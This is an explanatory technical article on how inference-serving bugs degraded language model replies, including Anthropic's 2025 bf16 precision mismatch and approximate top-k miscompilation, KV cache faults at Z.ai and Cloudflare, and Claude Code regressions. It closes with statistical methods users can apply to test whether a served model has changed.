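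The output corruption came from an optimization meant to speed up the servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so an English reply might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Only the Claude API had this problem. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an early Anthropic notice in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. In the notice, Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference software for degraded replies from Opus 4.1 between 17:30 UTC on 25 August and 02:00 UTC on 28 August. The models and dates match those of the output corruption.

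Anthropic has not described either of these faults as a precision mismatch. One sent requests to the wrong machines. The other produced bad probabilities, which Anthropic attributes only to a misconfiguration and a performance optimization.

The postmortem says Anthropic deployed the new sampling code on 25 August in its summary of the fault, but on 26 August in its technical explanation. The later date is more likely, because the postmortem's overview mentions deployments on both days, and the one on 25 August caused the output corruption. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status notices written during the incident, also dates this fault from 26 August.

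### The token that vanished at temperature zero

In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers sometimes excluded the most probable token at temperature zero and chose another. Its engineers deployed a workaround for that setting but did not yet know the cause.

The cause was that Claude's code computes next-token probabilities in bf16, while the TPU's vector processor is built for fp32. The vector processor handles most work other than matrix multiplication, including the comparisons involved in choosing a token. *Writing TPU kernels with Pallas*, a guide to programming these chips with Google's JAX library, advises converting lower-precision numbers to 32 bits before operations on individual values, because the hardware generally supports only 32-bit types for those operations.

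A compiler called XLA translates the model's code into instructions for the TPU. According to Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16*, XLA automatically inserts conversions between bf16 and fp32. Converting a number from bf16 to fp32 loses nothing, since XLA only adds sixteen zero bits to the end, but converting from fp32 to bf16 rounds it.

Suppose a program computes a probability, stores it in bf16 and then compares it with another number. The vector processor computes the probability in fp32, rounds it to bf16, and converts it back to fp32 for the comparison. A compiler can save time by skipping both conversions and comparing the original fp32 value.

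An XLA setting called `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits this kind of shortcut. A comment in Google's source code describes it as allowing XLA to increase the output precision of floating-point operations, so the program gets more precision than the programmer asked for. Google's code turns the setting on by default, and for most calculations the extra precision is harmless or even helpful.

A precision mismatch occurs if the compiler passes the fp32 value of a probability directly to one operation while another reads the rounded bf16 value from memory. According to Anthropic, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token were running at different precisions, so the token sometimes disappeared from consideration.

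This difference is hard to see in the source code, which specifies bf16 throughout, because it appears only after compilation. XLA has several stages that decide where a TPU program uses each format, and OpenXLA's guide to the compiler's optimization steps, *HLO Passes*, lists three of them. An edit to one line can therefore change the precision of a calculation elsewhere.

The change Anthropic merged on 11 August included a minimal program that reproduced the December problem and showed that XLA was behaving as designed. The mistake was in the sampling code, which relied on two operations agreeing even though the compiler was allowed to make them differ.

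### A worked example of the mismatch

This example is hypothetical and does not come from Anthropic's code. A sampler does greedy decoding by finding the highest probability in the list, then keeping every token whose probability is at least that high. If all the numbers have the same precision, the top token always passes, because its probability equals the maximum.

Let the top token have a probability of 0.3014. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.001953125 apart, and the two nearest to 0.3014 are 0.30078125 and 0.302734375. The first is closer, so the bf16 list contains 0.30078. But if the compiler has kept the maximum in fp32, the sampler still compares each entry with 0.3014. The test becomes

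0.30078 ≥ 0.3014,

which is false, so the sampler rejects the token it was supposed to choose.

The result depends on which way the probability rounds. A top probability of 0.3020 would round up to 0.30273 and pass the test. If the exact values are spread evenly between neighbouring bf16 numbers, about half of them round down and fail. Small changes in the probabilities, including those caused by a different batch, can therefore make a fault like this appear or disappear.

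The top token can be rejected even when no other token is nearly as probable. A probability of 0.97 rounds down to 0.96875, so the same test would reject that token even though all other tokens together have only 3%. Ordinary numerical variation, by contrast, changes the choice only between tokens that are nearly tied.

In this simplified sampler, the other tokens would also fail the test, because rounding never puts a smaller number above a larger one. The sampler would then have an empty list, and its next choice would depend on how the programmer had handled that case. For example, it might take the first token in the vocabulary.

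Comparing values at different precisions could also make the program pick the second most likely token. Suppose it compares the top token's bf16 value, 0.30078, with the second token's fp32 value, 0.3010. The second token appears to be ahead, although its true probability is lower. This error does little harm because it can only reverse two tokens that were almost tied. A mismatch in the cutoff test is more dangerous because a tiny rounding error can eliminate a token that was far ahead.

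Programmers could avoid the problem by doing both steps in fp32, or by using the token's position in the list instead of comparing its probability with a separately calculated maximum. They could also turn off the compiler setting, though this would make other parts of the program somewhat slower.

### The rewrite that removed the workaround

After finding the cause, the engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem. The rewrite also changed how the code handled probabilities at the top-p sampling limit.

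Low-precision arithmetic is prone to rounding errors near this limit. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.0039 apart, so a typical threshold of 0.999 would round to exactly 1. If the running total stood at 0.98828 and the next token had a probability of 0.001, the sum would round back to 0.98828. A long series of such tokens could leave the total unchanged, so the sampler would never reach its threshold. These examples illustrate the format and do not describe Anthropic's actual code, but they show why an engineer would want more precision there.

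The new code no longer contained the December workaround because, according to Anthropic, its engineers thought they had fixed the root cause. That was reasonable, since they had a small program that reproduced the old problem and an explanation for it. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate top-k operation that the servers used to find the most probable tokens.

The workaround's success had not revealed this. It had stopped the top token from disappearing at temperature zero, but that result would have looked the same whether one fault or two had been responsible. The mismatch was also enough to explain the December observations, so the engineers had no obvious reason to look for another fault.

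### How approximate top-k works

In top-p sampling, the server adds up token probabilities in order, starting with the most probable token. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more, and its servers used approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly.

Chern, Hechtman and colleagues at Google designed the algorithm in *TPU-KNN* (2022) for a different purpose, finding the points in a large database closest to a given point. TPUs multiply matrices very fast but do everything else much more slowly. The team estimated that for every score a TPU v4 computes from 128 products, it can perform only about four simple operations, such as comparisons, without holding up the matrix multiplication. They concluded that a general exact top-k could not run efficiently within this limit, and designed an approximate one whose first stage needs three operations per score.

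That first stage divides the list of scores into bins and keeps only the highest score in each. The second stage sorts the remaining scores and returns the k highest. *Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with twenty numbers in four bins. Two of the three highest numbers fall in the same bin, so the first stage discards the smaller one. The second stage then returns three numbers, one of which is not among the three highest in the original list.

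Using more bins makes such collisions rarer but leaves more numbers to sort. Chern and colleagues treat the k highest scores as balls thrown at random into L bins. The expected recall, meaning the average share of the true top k that the algorithm finds, is then at least

((L − 1)/L)^(k − 1).

The formula gives the chance that a particular ball has a bin to itself. The programmer chooses a target recall, and the operation calculates the number of bins needed. The default target is 95%, according to JAX's documentation of the function, `approx_max_k`. At that target, finding the 100 most probable tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 requires about 1,931 bins of about 52 tokens each.

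The actual recall is higher than the formula predicts, because when two of the highest scores share a bin, the formula counts both as lost, although the algorithm keeps the larger one. Samaga and colleagues derived a bound that halves the number of bins needed for a given target recall.

The approximation saves a lot of time on some tasks. Samaga and colleagues measured how long a TPU v5e took to find the highest 2% of the internal values in one part of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. The exact operation took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced those values, and the approximate one took 9 times as long. Their own version, which can use fewer bins because it keeps several values from each, took less time than the multiplication. These figures are for values inside the model, so they don't show how much time Anthropic saved when choosing tokens.

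### The error that the algorithm permits

The first stage can drop a token only if a token with an equal or higher score is in the same bin. A token ranked j has j − 1 tokens above it, so if tokens are placed at random in L bins, the chance of dropping it is 1 − ((L − 1)/L)^(j − 1). For the 1,931 bins above, the chances are as follows.

| Token's true rank | Chance that the algorithm misses it |
|---|---|
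| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 5.0% |

On average, the algorithm would miss between two and three of the top 100 tokens, mostly from the lower end of the list. Those tokens usually have very small probabilities, so missing them hardly changes the reply. Anthropic likewise justifies using the approximation by saying that its inaccuracies should affect only the least probable tokens.

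The server should never lose the most probable token, even with a recall target of 95%. That token has the highest probability in whichever bin it is assigned to, so the first stage keeps it, and the exact sort in the second stage then puts it first.

The only exception is an exact tie. If two tokens share the highest score and fall in the same bin, the algorithm may keep either one. JAX's documentation also warns that tied items may come back in a different order. Ties are fairly common in bf16, but the algorithm still returns a token with the highest score.

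Random placement is also a simplification. Samaga and colleagues describe bins made up of items a fixed number of places apart in the list. The order of a model's vocabulary doesn't change, so with a given set of bins, two tokens either always share a bin or never do. Some pairs could therefore collide much more often than average, but the algorithm would still keep the higher-scoring token and discard only the lower one.

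The imaginary customer-support agent from earlier shows how much depends on which token is missing.

| Next step | Complete list | Least probable token missing | Most probable token missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 63.7% | 64.9% | 0 |
| Escalate the case | 20.2% | 20.6% | 55.6% |
| Ask for clarification | 14.2% | 14.5% | 39.1% |
| Deny the request | 1.9% | 0 | 5.2% |

The probabilities of the other tokens barely change if the token for denying the request is missing. But without the token for looking up the order, the agent cannot take the most sensible step and becomes almost three times as likely to deny the request. With greedy decoding, it would then escalate every time.

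Losing the most probable token does the most damage when that token has nearly all the probability. Suppose a program needs a closing bracket and the model gives it a probability of 99%. If the server loses that token, it has to choose from tokens that share the remaining 1%. Those may all be wrong, and the model then has to continue from the mistake.

### What the compiler bug did

On Anthropic's servers, the approximate top-k operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

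Anthropic's engineers isolated the bug in a short program and sent the program to the XLA engineers who had developed the algorithm. It gave correct results on a CPU. This is good evidence that the algorithm was sound and that Anthropic was calling it properly, because an error in the algorithm or the call should have affected the CPU too. The remaining explanation was a miscompilation, meaning that XLA had translated correct code into incorrect TPU instructions.

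Such a short program lets engineers change one condition at a time without running an entire language model. It was hard to write in this case because the bug's behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after the top-k operation, and on whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools. Removing unrelated code or trying to inspect the bug could therefore make it disappear.

A likely reason is that compilers can combine operations instead of translating them one by one. Samaga and colleagues explain that XLA can often combine the first stage of approximate top-k with the matrix multiplication before it, so that the vector processor handles the scores as they arrive. This avoids writing the scores to memory and reading them back, but it makes the instructions for top-k depend on the surrounding code. Using a debugging tool to output an intermediate result may prevent the compiler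 from combining the operations, and the new instructions may not contain the error.

Batch size can matter for a similar reason. XLA compiles programs for arrays of particular sizes, so a server may use one compiled version for a batch of 16 and another for a batch of 32. If only one version is faulty, the same prompt can fail at one batch size and succeed at the other. Anthropic did not publish the batch sizes involved or identify the faulty step inside the compiler, so this explanation is an inference from the symptoms.

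The compiler bug discarded the token with the highest logit without changing the logits themselves. From outside, its symptoms could look like the harmless batch effects described in the previous section, which change the last digits of the logits.

Anthropic has not said how often this happened. Even a low rate could have affected many replies, because a server chooses hundreds of tokens for a typical answer. If it lost the top token once in every 1,000 steps, about 39% of 500-token replies would contain at least one such mistake. Many of those replies might still reach the right answer, because Claude often recovers from isolated errors. This is one reason Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem.

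### Which models had the bug

Anthropic confirmed the bug in only one of the three models it named, Haiku 3.5, where its engineers first observed it. The company rolled back the new sampling code for that model on 4 September.

Anthropic later noticed user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with the bug, and it rolled back the code for that model on 12 September. Neither the routing error nor the output corruption affected Opus 3, which makes these reports stronger evidence, though still weaker than a reproduction by engineers. In a status notice that day, Anthropic stated that the bug had affected Opus 3, but in its postmortem five days later it wrote only that it believed this could have happened.

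The evidence is weakest for Sonnet 4. After a long investigation, Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on that model, and it rolled the code back only as a precaution. Its 9 September notice had been more definite, listing both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as affected, with an end date of 5 September.

User complaints can't show whether the precision bug affected Sonnet 4, because the model had both of the other faults in the same weeks. A bad reply on 1 September might have come from a misrouted request or from corrupted probabilities. The engineers' failure to reproduce the bug doesn't rule it out either, since it depended on batch size, configuration and neighbouring operations, and they may not have recreated the right combination.

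All the confirmed and suspected cases were on Anthropic's own service, and the company reported that the bug did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic published the share of traffic affected only for the routing error, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people received worse replies because of the compiler bug, or whether it did more harm than the other two faults.

### The repair

Rolling back the sampling code stopped the immediate problem but restored a workaround that hid the faulty operation. Anthropic therefore made a more lasting change by replacing approximate top-k with exact top-k and moving some additional operations to fp32, while it worked with the XLA team on the compiler.

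The two changes address different causes, and neither would have been enough alone. Exact top-k avoids the operation that the compiler had translated wrongly, but its results could still have gone to a test that used a different precision. Using fp32 more consistently makes two operations less likely to compute different values for the same probability, but a server running approximate top-k in fp32 could still have hit the compiler bug.

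The engineers had chosen the approximation because it made the servers substantially faster. During the investigation, they found that the exact operation was no longer prohibitively slow. Anthropic accepted the remaining loss of efficiency, which it described as minor, but did not publish a figure.

Even this correct fix could slightly change some replies. Exact top-k finds low-probability tokens that the approximation would have missed, so the server may include a different set of tokens near the top-p threshold. Anthropic advised that, in rare cases, users might benefit from adjusting p.

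## What other serving faults looked like to users

In 2025, Anthropic's engineers received complaints for weeks before they found the cause. Other operators have had similar experiences, and several have published what their users saw and what caused it. Their accounts suggest that engineers can tell little about the cause from a bad reply alone. The circumstances in which bad replies appear, such as heavy load or very long prompts, are usually more informative.

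### Gibberish from faulty kernels

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started sending users strings of words that made no sense. According to OpenAI's status page *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company identified the problem seven minutes after announcing an investigation. It was monitoring the service 72 minutes later and declared ChatGPT normal about seven and a half hours after the first notice. OpenAI did not say when the first bad reply appeared, so the fault may have lasted longer.

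On 22 February, OpenAI blamed an optimization that had introduced a bug into the step where the model picks the numbers that stand for tokens. The model had chosen "slightly wrong numbers". More technically, inference kernels had produced incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI did not name the kernels or the configurations, or say how many users were affected.

This explanation fits more than one kind of fault. The kernels may have computed wrong logits, making improbable words look probable, or the logits may have been right and a later kernel returned the wrong token numbers. Neighbouring numbers in a vocabulary often belong to unrelated tokens, so an off-by-one error could produce an unrelated word. The incident was clearly a serving fault, but nothing OpenAI published shows that rounding or a precision mismatch caused it.

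A very high temperature produces gibberish even when the kernels are correct, and sampling from the whole vocabulary without cutting off the tail can do the same. Users can tell from the text that the server often picks improbable tokens, but not whether the probabilities, the token selection or the sampling settings are responsible.

How bad the text looks depends largely on how often the fault occurs. If a kernel picks a wrong token once in ten steps, most sentences contain at least one, and the model has to continue from each mistake. Users will probably report this within hours. If the kernel picks a wrong token only once in a thousand steps, as in the earlier calculation for Claude's compiler bug, users may notice only that answers are slightly less reliable, and the fault could go on for weeks.

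### Garbled replies from a mixed-up cache

In 2026, users of GLM-5, a model family from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), reported that the models produced garbled text, repeated themselves and inserted rare characters during complex programming tasks. Z.ai explained why in a blog post, *Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving*, and TraeAI's *Scaling Pain* (2026) dates the Chinese version to 30 April. A news summary of the post, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, puts the traffic at hundreds of millions of coding-agent calls a day.

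Z.ai's engineers could not reproduce the symptoms in a standard test environment. When they simulated the live service and raised the load, 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests went wrong. This suggested that the model was fine and that the servers were mishandling requests under heavy load. After weeks of work, the engineers found two faults in how the servers handled the KV cache.

The first fault arose because Z.ai runs prefill and decoding on separate groups of GPUs. Prefill is limited mainly by arithmetic and decoding mainly by memory, so an operator can set up each group for its own work. The prefill machine sends the prompt's keys and values over the network and writes them directly into the decoding machine's memory. If a request stops early while some of its data is still on the way, the decoding machine frees the memory and gives it to a second request. The late data then overwrites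 part of the second request's cache, and the model continues writing from a mixture of two prompts.

To prevent this, Z.ai made the decoding machine wait for confirmation that the prefill machine had either finished writing or never started. The rate of anomalous replies fell from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. The rate in the simulation had been higher, at 0.03% to 0.05%, perhaps because the engineers had deliberately raised the load.

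The second fault involved HiCache, a system that loads stored keys and values back into GPU memory while the GPU is computing. The GPU could read an entry before it had arrived. The engineers added a step that makes the computation wait for the data.

Both faults were caused by timing, and neither was numerical. The keys and values could be correct to the last bit and still belong to another request, so computing everything in fp32 would not have helped. From outside, though, the faults looked much like the compiler bug in Claude, because they came and went with conditions users could not see, and a prompt that had failed would work when engineers tried it in isolation.

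Z.ai also found a way to recognise the bad replies without reading them. Its servers use speculative decoding, in which a fast predictor proposes several tokens and the full model checks them together and keeps those that pass. *GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, gives an average acceptance length of 2.76, roughly the number of tokens gained from each check. This length dropped when the cache was wrong, presumably because the predictor could not predict the resulting nonsense. It rose when replies repeated themselves, since a loop is easy to predict.

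The servers now stop a reply if the acceptance length is below 1.4 once the reply has passed 128 tokens, or if the model accepts more than 96% of the proposed tokens. The second check can misfire because correct output, such as a coding agent's copy of a long file, may also be very predictable.

### Fluent replies containing other people's text

A related cache fault at Cloudflare was much harder to notice because customers received no error message and the replies read fluently. From 27 August to 9 September 2026, replies from GLM-5.3 on Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running open models, could include text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source serving program.

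Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, explains how the two mistakes combined. Cloudflare had set the model to accept 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on its prefill machines could hold only 681,280. The company knew about the gap before launch and assumed that SGLang would answer longer prompts with an error. SGLang did reject them, but it replaced each one with a single-token placeholder. With prefill and decoding on separate machines, the rejected request still continued to decoding. The prefill machine wrote one page of cache memory, but the decoding machine read all the pages it had reserved for the full prompt. SGLang does not erase pages between requests, to save time, so the remaining pages still held pieces of earlier requests.

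Cloudflare counted 155 affected replies, all to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens. Its tests had checked the status codes and speed of replies but not their content. Gadi Evron, a security researcher at Knostic, reported the fault through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme. *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu* (Baba Aissa, 2026) dates Evron's report to 8 September, one day before the fix. Cloudflare published its account on 26 October. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the fault, but did not say whether it had told the customers whose text had leaked.

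Another SGLang user had reported the same bug on 6 July, more than seven weeks before the trouble at Cloudflare began. That user described the output as garbage and did not mention a leak. The two symptoms seem to call for different specialists, even though the same bug caused both. Which symptom appears probably depends on what the unwritten pages contain, because the model can continue someone else's conversation coherently only if long stretches of it are intact.

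The SGLang team has since described a wider class of faults in which late writes from a cancelled request end up in another request's cache, as in Z.ai's first fault. According to Cornelißen, standard configurations have been vulnerable since the 0.4 series of early 2025, so other operators may have had the same problem without finding its cause.

Checks on the cache can catch some of these errors. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes giving every cache page a tag that changes when the page goes to a new request, and stopping a reply if it is about to read a page with the wrong tag. This reduced throughput by less than 1% in Cloudflare's tests. However, the tags show only which request a page belongs to. In the GLM-5.3 fault, the pages seem to have belonged to the right request but still held old data, so tags alone might have missed it. SGLang offers a checksum that compares the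 transferred data, but it is off by default because of the extra work, and it does not yet cover every type of model.

### Top-k selection inside attention

One case from the same family of models does involve a number-sorting operation like the one behind Claude's trouble. GLM-5 uses sparse attention, which saves time on long texts by reading only part of the cache. An indexer scores the earlier tokens, a top-k operation selects the 2,048 with the highest scores, and attention uses only those, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text.

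Some fast top-k kernels are nondeterministic, so they can select different tokens from identical scores. The *GLM-5* report found that this badly disrupted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. An inference engine generates the attempts, then a separate training engine recomputes the probability of every token and adjusts the weights. The method depends on both engines running the same model, but if their indexers select different tokens, they will compute different probabilities for the same text.

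The team measured the disagreement with a ratio for each token,

ρ = (probability in the training engine) / (probability in the inference engine),

and ignored tokens for which ρ was below 1/2 or above 2. A token with a probability of 30% in training and 10% in inference has a ratio of 3, so the model learns nothing from it. This safeguard was not enough. With nondeterministic top-k kernels, performance fell drastically after only a few training steps, and so did entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens. PyTorch's ordinary top-k function was slightly slower but deterministic, and the team reports substantial gains from using it. It published no figures for the gains or the loss of speed.

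Recording the inference engine's selections and reusing them in training would also have made the two engines agree. Trainers do this for mixture-of-experts models, which make only a few selections per token. Here, a reply of 10,000 tokens would mean storing about 20 million positions for each indexer, and the team judged the storage and communication impractical.

None of this shows that the public got worse answers from GLM-5. Training requires two engines to agree closely over many steps, while a user sees the output of only one. A top-k kernel that breaks ties differently among tokens ranked around 2,048th should normally affect a reply as little as other numerical variation does. A kernel that lost the highest-scoring tokens would be far more harmful, because the model could miss the passage a question was about and would then seem forgetful to the user.

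### Worse answers from servers that worked correctly

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product. The company confirmed early on that its API and inference layer were unaffected.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Effect |
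|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse programming |

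The first change worked as intended. Claude Code had been thinking for so long that its interface sometimes appeared frozen, and Anthropic's tests had found only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change after users objected.

The second was a bug in a change meant to save money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made a particular edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. By then the server would have discarded its cached copy of the conversation, so a shorter text would be cheaper to process. But Claude Code also deleted the reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, it deleted even the reasoning from the current turn.

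This bug also involved caching but had little else in common with Z.ai's. Z.ai's servers read the wrong keys and values for the right prompt, whereas Claude Code sent an incomplete conversation that the server processed correctly, so even a flawless copy of the model would have missed the same context.

Some users also found they were reaching their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible, because each deletion changed the conversation and prevented the server from reusing its cache. This complaint was a better clue than the forgetfulness, because relatively few of the many things that can make a model forgetful also make every turn use up more of a user's limit.

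The bug still took over a week to find. It had passed human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

The third change added two sentences to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany a user's request, to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. When it later removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

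The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic disclosed the dates, the models and the text of the instruction, but not how many people each change affected. It said that specific, reproducible examples from users had made the diagnosis possible.

Users often suspect quantization when answers seem duller. That is possible, but careful quantization may have little effect on test scores. For *Smaller, faster, safer*, Cloudflare tested Kimi K2.6 with cached values in 16 and 8 bits, and GLM 5.2 with weights in 8 and 4 bits. The largest drop on any standard test was one percentage point, from 80.29% to 79.29% on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro. The tests were mostly school maths and multiple-choice questions, so they are a poor measure of performance in long programming sessions. Even so, two sentences of instructions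 lowered Claude Code's score on one test by more than the largest drop Cloudflare measured from halving the number of bits.

### From symptom to cause

In most of these cases, the conditions under which the fault appeared narrowed the search more than the faulty text did. Every affected prompt at Cloudflare was longer than 681,280 tokens, which was exactly the capacity of the prefill cache. Claude Code got worse while the API did not, which placed the cause in the product. Z.ai's faults appeared under heavy load, which suggested a timing problem. Load is a weaker clue than the other two because it also changes the batch size, and a numerical fault such as Claude's compiler bug can depend on batch size.

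None of the operators in this section attributed bad replies to the public to rounding or a number format. OpenAI's faulty kernels are the closest case, but its explanation does not settle whether either was involved. Numerical faults are not necessarily rare, since companies publish few accounts of them and are least likely to publish one for the mildest faults. Still, these cases show that strange text is poor evidence of a precision bug in particular. For instance, foreign characters appeared in Anthropic's corrupted output in 2025, which the company attributed to a misconfiguration, and a bug has made OpenAI's programming tool Codex switch languages.

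| Symptom | Causes in documented cases | Other causes to check | Does it narrow the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign or rare characters | Misconfigured optimization (Claude, 2025); cache timing (GLM-5) | Foreign text in the prompt or in a tool's output | Partly. If nothing in the input explains them, a serving fault is more likely than a product setting |
| Gibberish | Wrong kernel results (ChatGPT); cache faults (GLM-5, SGLang) | Very high temperature; sampling without cutting off the tail | Partly. Ordinary numerical variation is very unlikely, but kernels, cache and settings all remain possible |
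| Repetition | Cache faults (GLM-5); lost reasoning (Claude Code) | Greedy decoding, which can loop on a healthy server | Slightly. Looping words suggest a problem in decoding or the cache, and repeated work suggests lost context |
| Duller or forgetful answers | Misrouting and the compiler bug (Claude, 2025); lower effort, lost reasoning and a new instruction (Claude Code) | Quantization; a changed model; harder questions; chance | No |
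| Other people's text | Unwritten cache pages (GLM-5.3 at Cloudflare) | Invented or memorised text that only looks private | Yes, if the text matches another request. The fault is then in the cache or elsewhere in the handling of requests |

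## What a user can establish from outside

A customer who suspects that a model has got worse can normally see only its replies, not the logits, the batch sizes or the server's software. A careful customer can often show that the output has changed, but finding the cause is much harder. Most of the public arguments over Claude and ChatGPT have been about the cause.

### Why users contradict each other

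During the 2025 incident, Anthropic received reports that seemed to contradict one another, because each of the three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on each platform. When a load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more people to the wrong servers, others still saw normal replies.

Sticky routing, which keeps each user on the same server, can also make accurate user reports contradict each other. Suppose 1% of servers are faulty and return only bad replies, and a thousand people send 100 requests each. If every request goes to a random server, about 630 people get at least one bad reply, but most of them get only one or two and can easily blame chance. With sticky routing, about ten people get only bad replies and the other 990 get none. The total is about 1,000 bad replies in both cases.

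Random sampling also hides faults. A model sometimes fails a hard task on a working server and sometimes succeeds on a faulty one, so a user learns very little from one retry.

Few users have saved old replies to compare with new ones, and their own work changes in the meantime. Complaints about OpenAI's Codex increased after the launch of a new model in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's investigators had found no single large cause. However, users had attached more external tools over time, and a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which Codex summarises a long conversation and starts again from the summary. In tests, performance fell with each compaction. A user could therefore get worse results from an unchanged model by working in longer sessions.

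### Three failures in ten tries

Suppose a programmer's usual prompt failed once in ten tries last month and fails three times in ten today. The failure rate has tripled, but there are only four failures in twenty tries. If nothing has changed, those four failures are equally likely to fall anywhere among the twenty. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that at least three of them fall in today's ten:

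[C(10,3) × C(10,1) + C(10,4)] / C(20,4) = (1,200 + 210) / 4,845 ≈ 0.29

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven more than a quarter of the time, so the result is almost no evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show that the service is healthy either. With one failure in the first ten tries, the programmer would need at least six in the second ten to get a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05. With the same failure rates over 100 tries in each set, or 10 failures in the first and 30 in the second, the p-value would be below 0.001.

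Even 0.29 may make the evidence look stronger than it is. People tend to start counting after a bad run makes them suspicious, and that run should not count as part of the test. Ten retries in one conversation are also weaker evidence than ten tries in separate conversations, because sticky routing may send the retries to the same server and the earlier failures stay in the model's context. If a thousand users of an unchanged service each ran one test at the 0.05 level, up to about fifty would find a decline, and they would be the most likely to post about it.

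### Running a fair comparison

Checking works best when it starts before anything seems wrong. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who use models to label text, recommends keeping an audit set, a fixed sample of items with known properties such as agreed human labels. The researcher records the provider, exact model version and settings, and reruns the set whenever any of them changes. The guide adds that regular reruns are more important because API users usually can't control numerical precision.

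It suggests quarterly checks for long studies, but these are too infrequent to catch many serving faults. By Willison's count, the degradation of Opus 4.1 in August 2025 lasted 56.5 hours, so even a weekly test could have missed it.

A user who has saved some old replies can then proceed as follows.

1. Request a dated model version, since a provider may point a name ending in "latest" at a new model. Keep the prompts, temperature, length limit, reasoning effort and tools the same as before.
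2. Run each prompt many times in new conversations, at different hours and on different days, and from more than one account if possible.
3. When comparing two things that are both still available, such as two accounts, alternate between them in random order so that both meet the same server load. Last month's service is no longer available, so a comparison with the past needs old runs from several different days to show how much the results varied when nothing seemed wrong.
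4. Mix the old and new replies before grading them, so that the grader doesn't know which are which.
5. Repeat the test through the API, without the application.

Sending a prompt directly to the API would have helped in spring 2026, when Claude Code got worse while the API was unaffected. A prompt saved from before the trouble tests the model and its servers. But the application's current prompt, with its new instructions or missing history, may reproduce the application's fault and wrongly suggest that the model is at fault. Users can also install an older version of the application and run it against the same model. OpenAI's investigators ran this kind of test on every version of Codex's command-line program from 0.40 onwards.

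The API also has software between the user and the model. Tibo describes comparing the tokens that reached the model across several months of API versions and finding two extra newline characters around the description of the tools, which the team judged harmless. Customers can't run this check because they can't see the exact tokens the model receives.

### Comparing whole sets of replies

Grading a reply as right or wrong throws away most of the information in it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to compare the text itself. The user collects several replies to each prompt from the old service and from the new one, then counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If A is the average number of matches between two old replies, B between two new ones, and C between an old one and a new one, the test statistic is

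A + B − 2C.

Suppose pairs of replies from the same period match in 20 of 50 positions on average, while pairs with one reply from each period match in only 14. The statistic is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12, and it would be about zero if nothing had changed. To find out whether 12 is unusually large, the user shuffles the replies between the old and new groups many times and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least 12.

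In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling fp16 from fp32. This is partly an advantage, because it also makes the test less likely to flag harmless numerical variation.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider. All of them offered Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, and 11 produced output that differed from a reference copy's. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Different output is not necessarily worse, though. On a programming test, the size of the difference accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how far scores diverged from the reference copy's.

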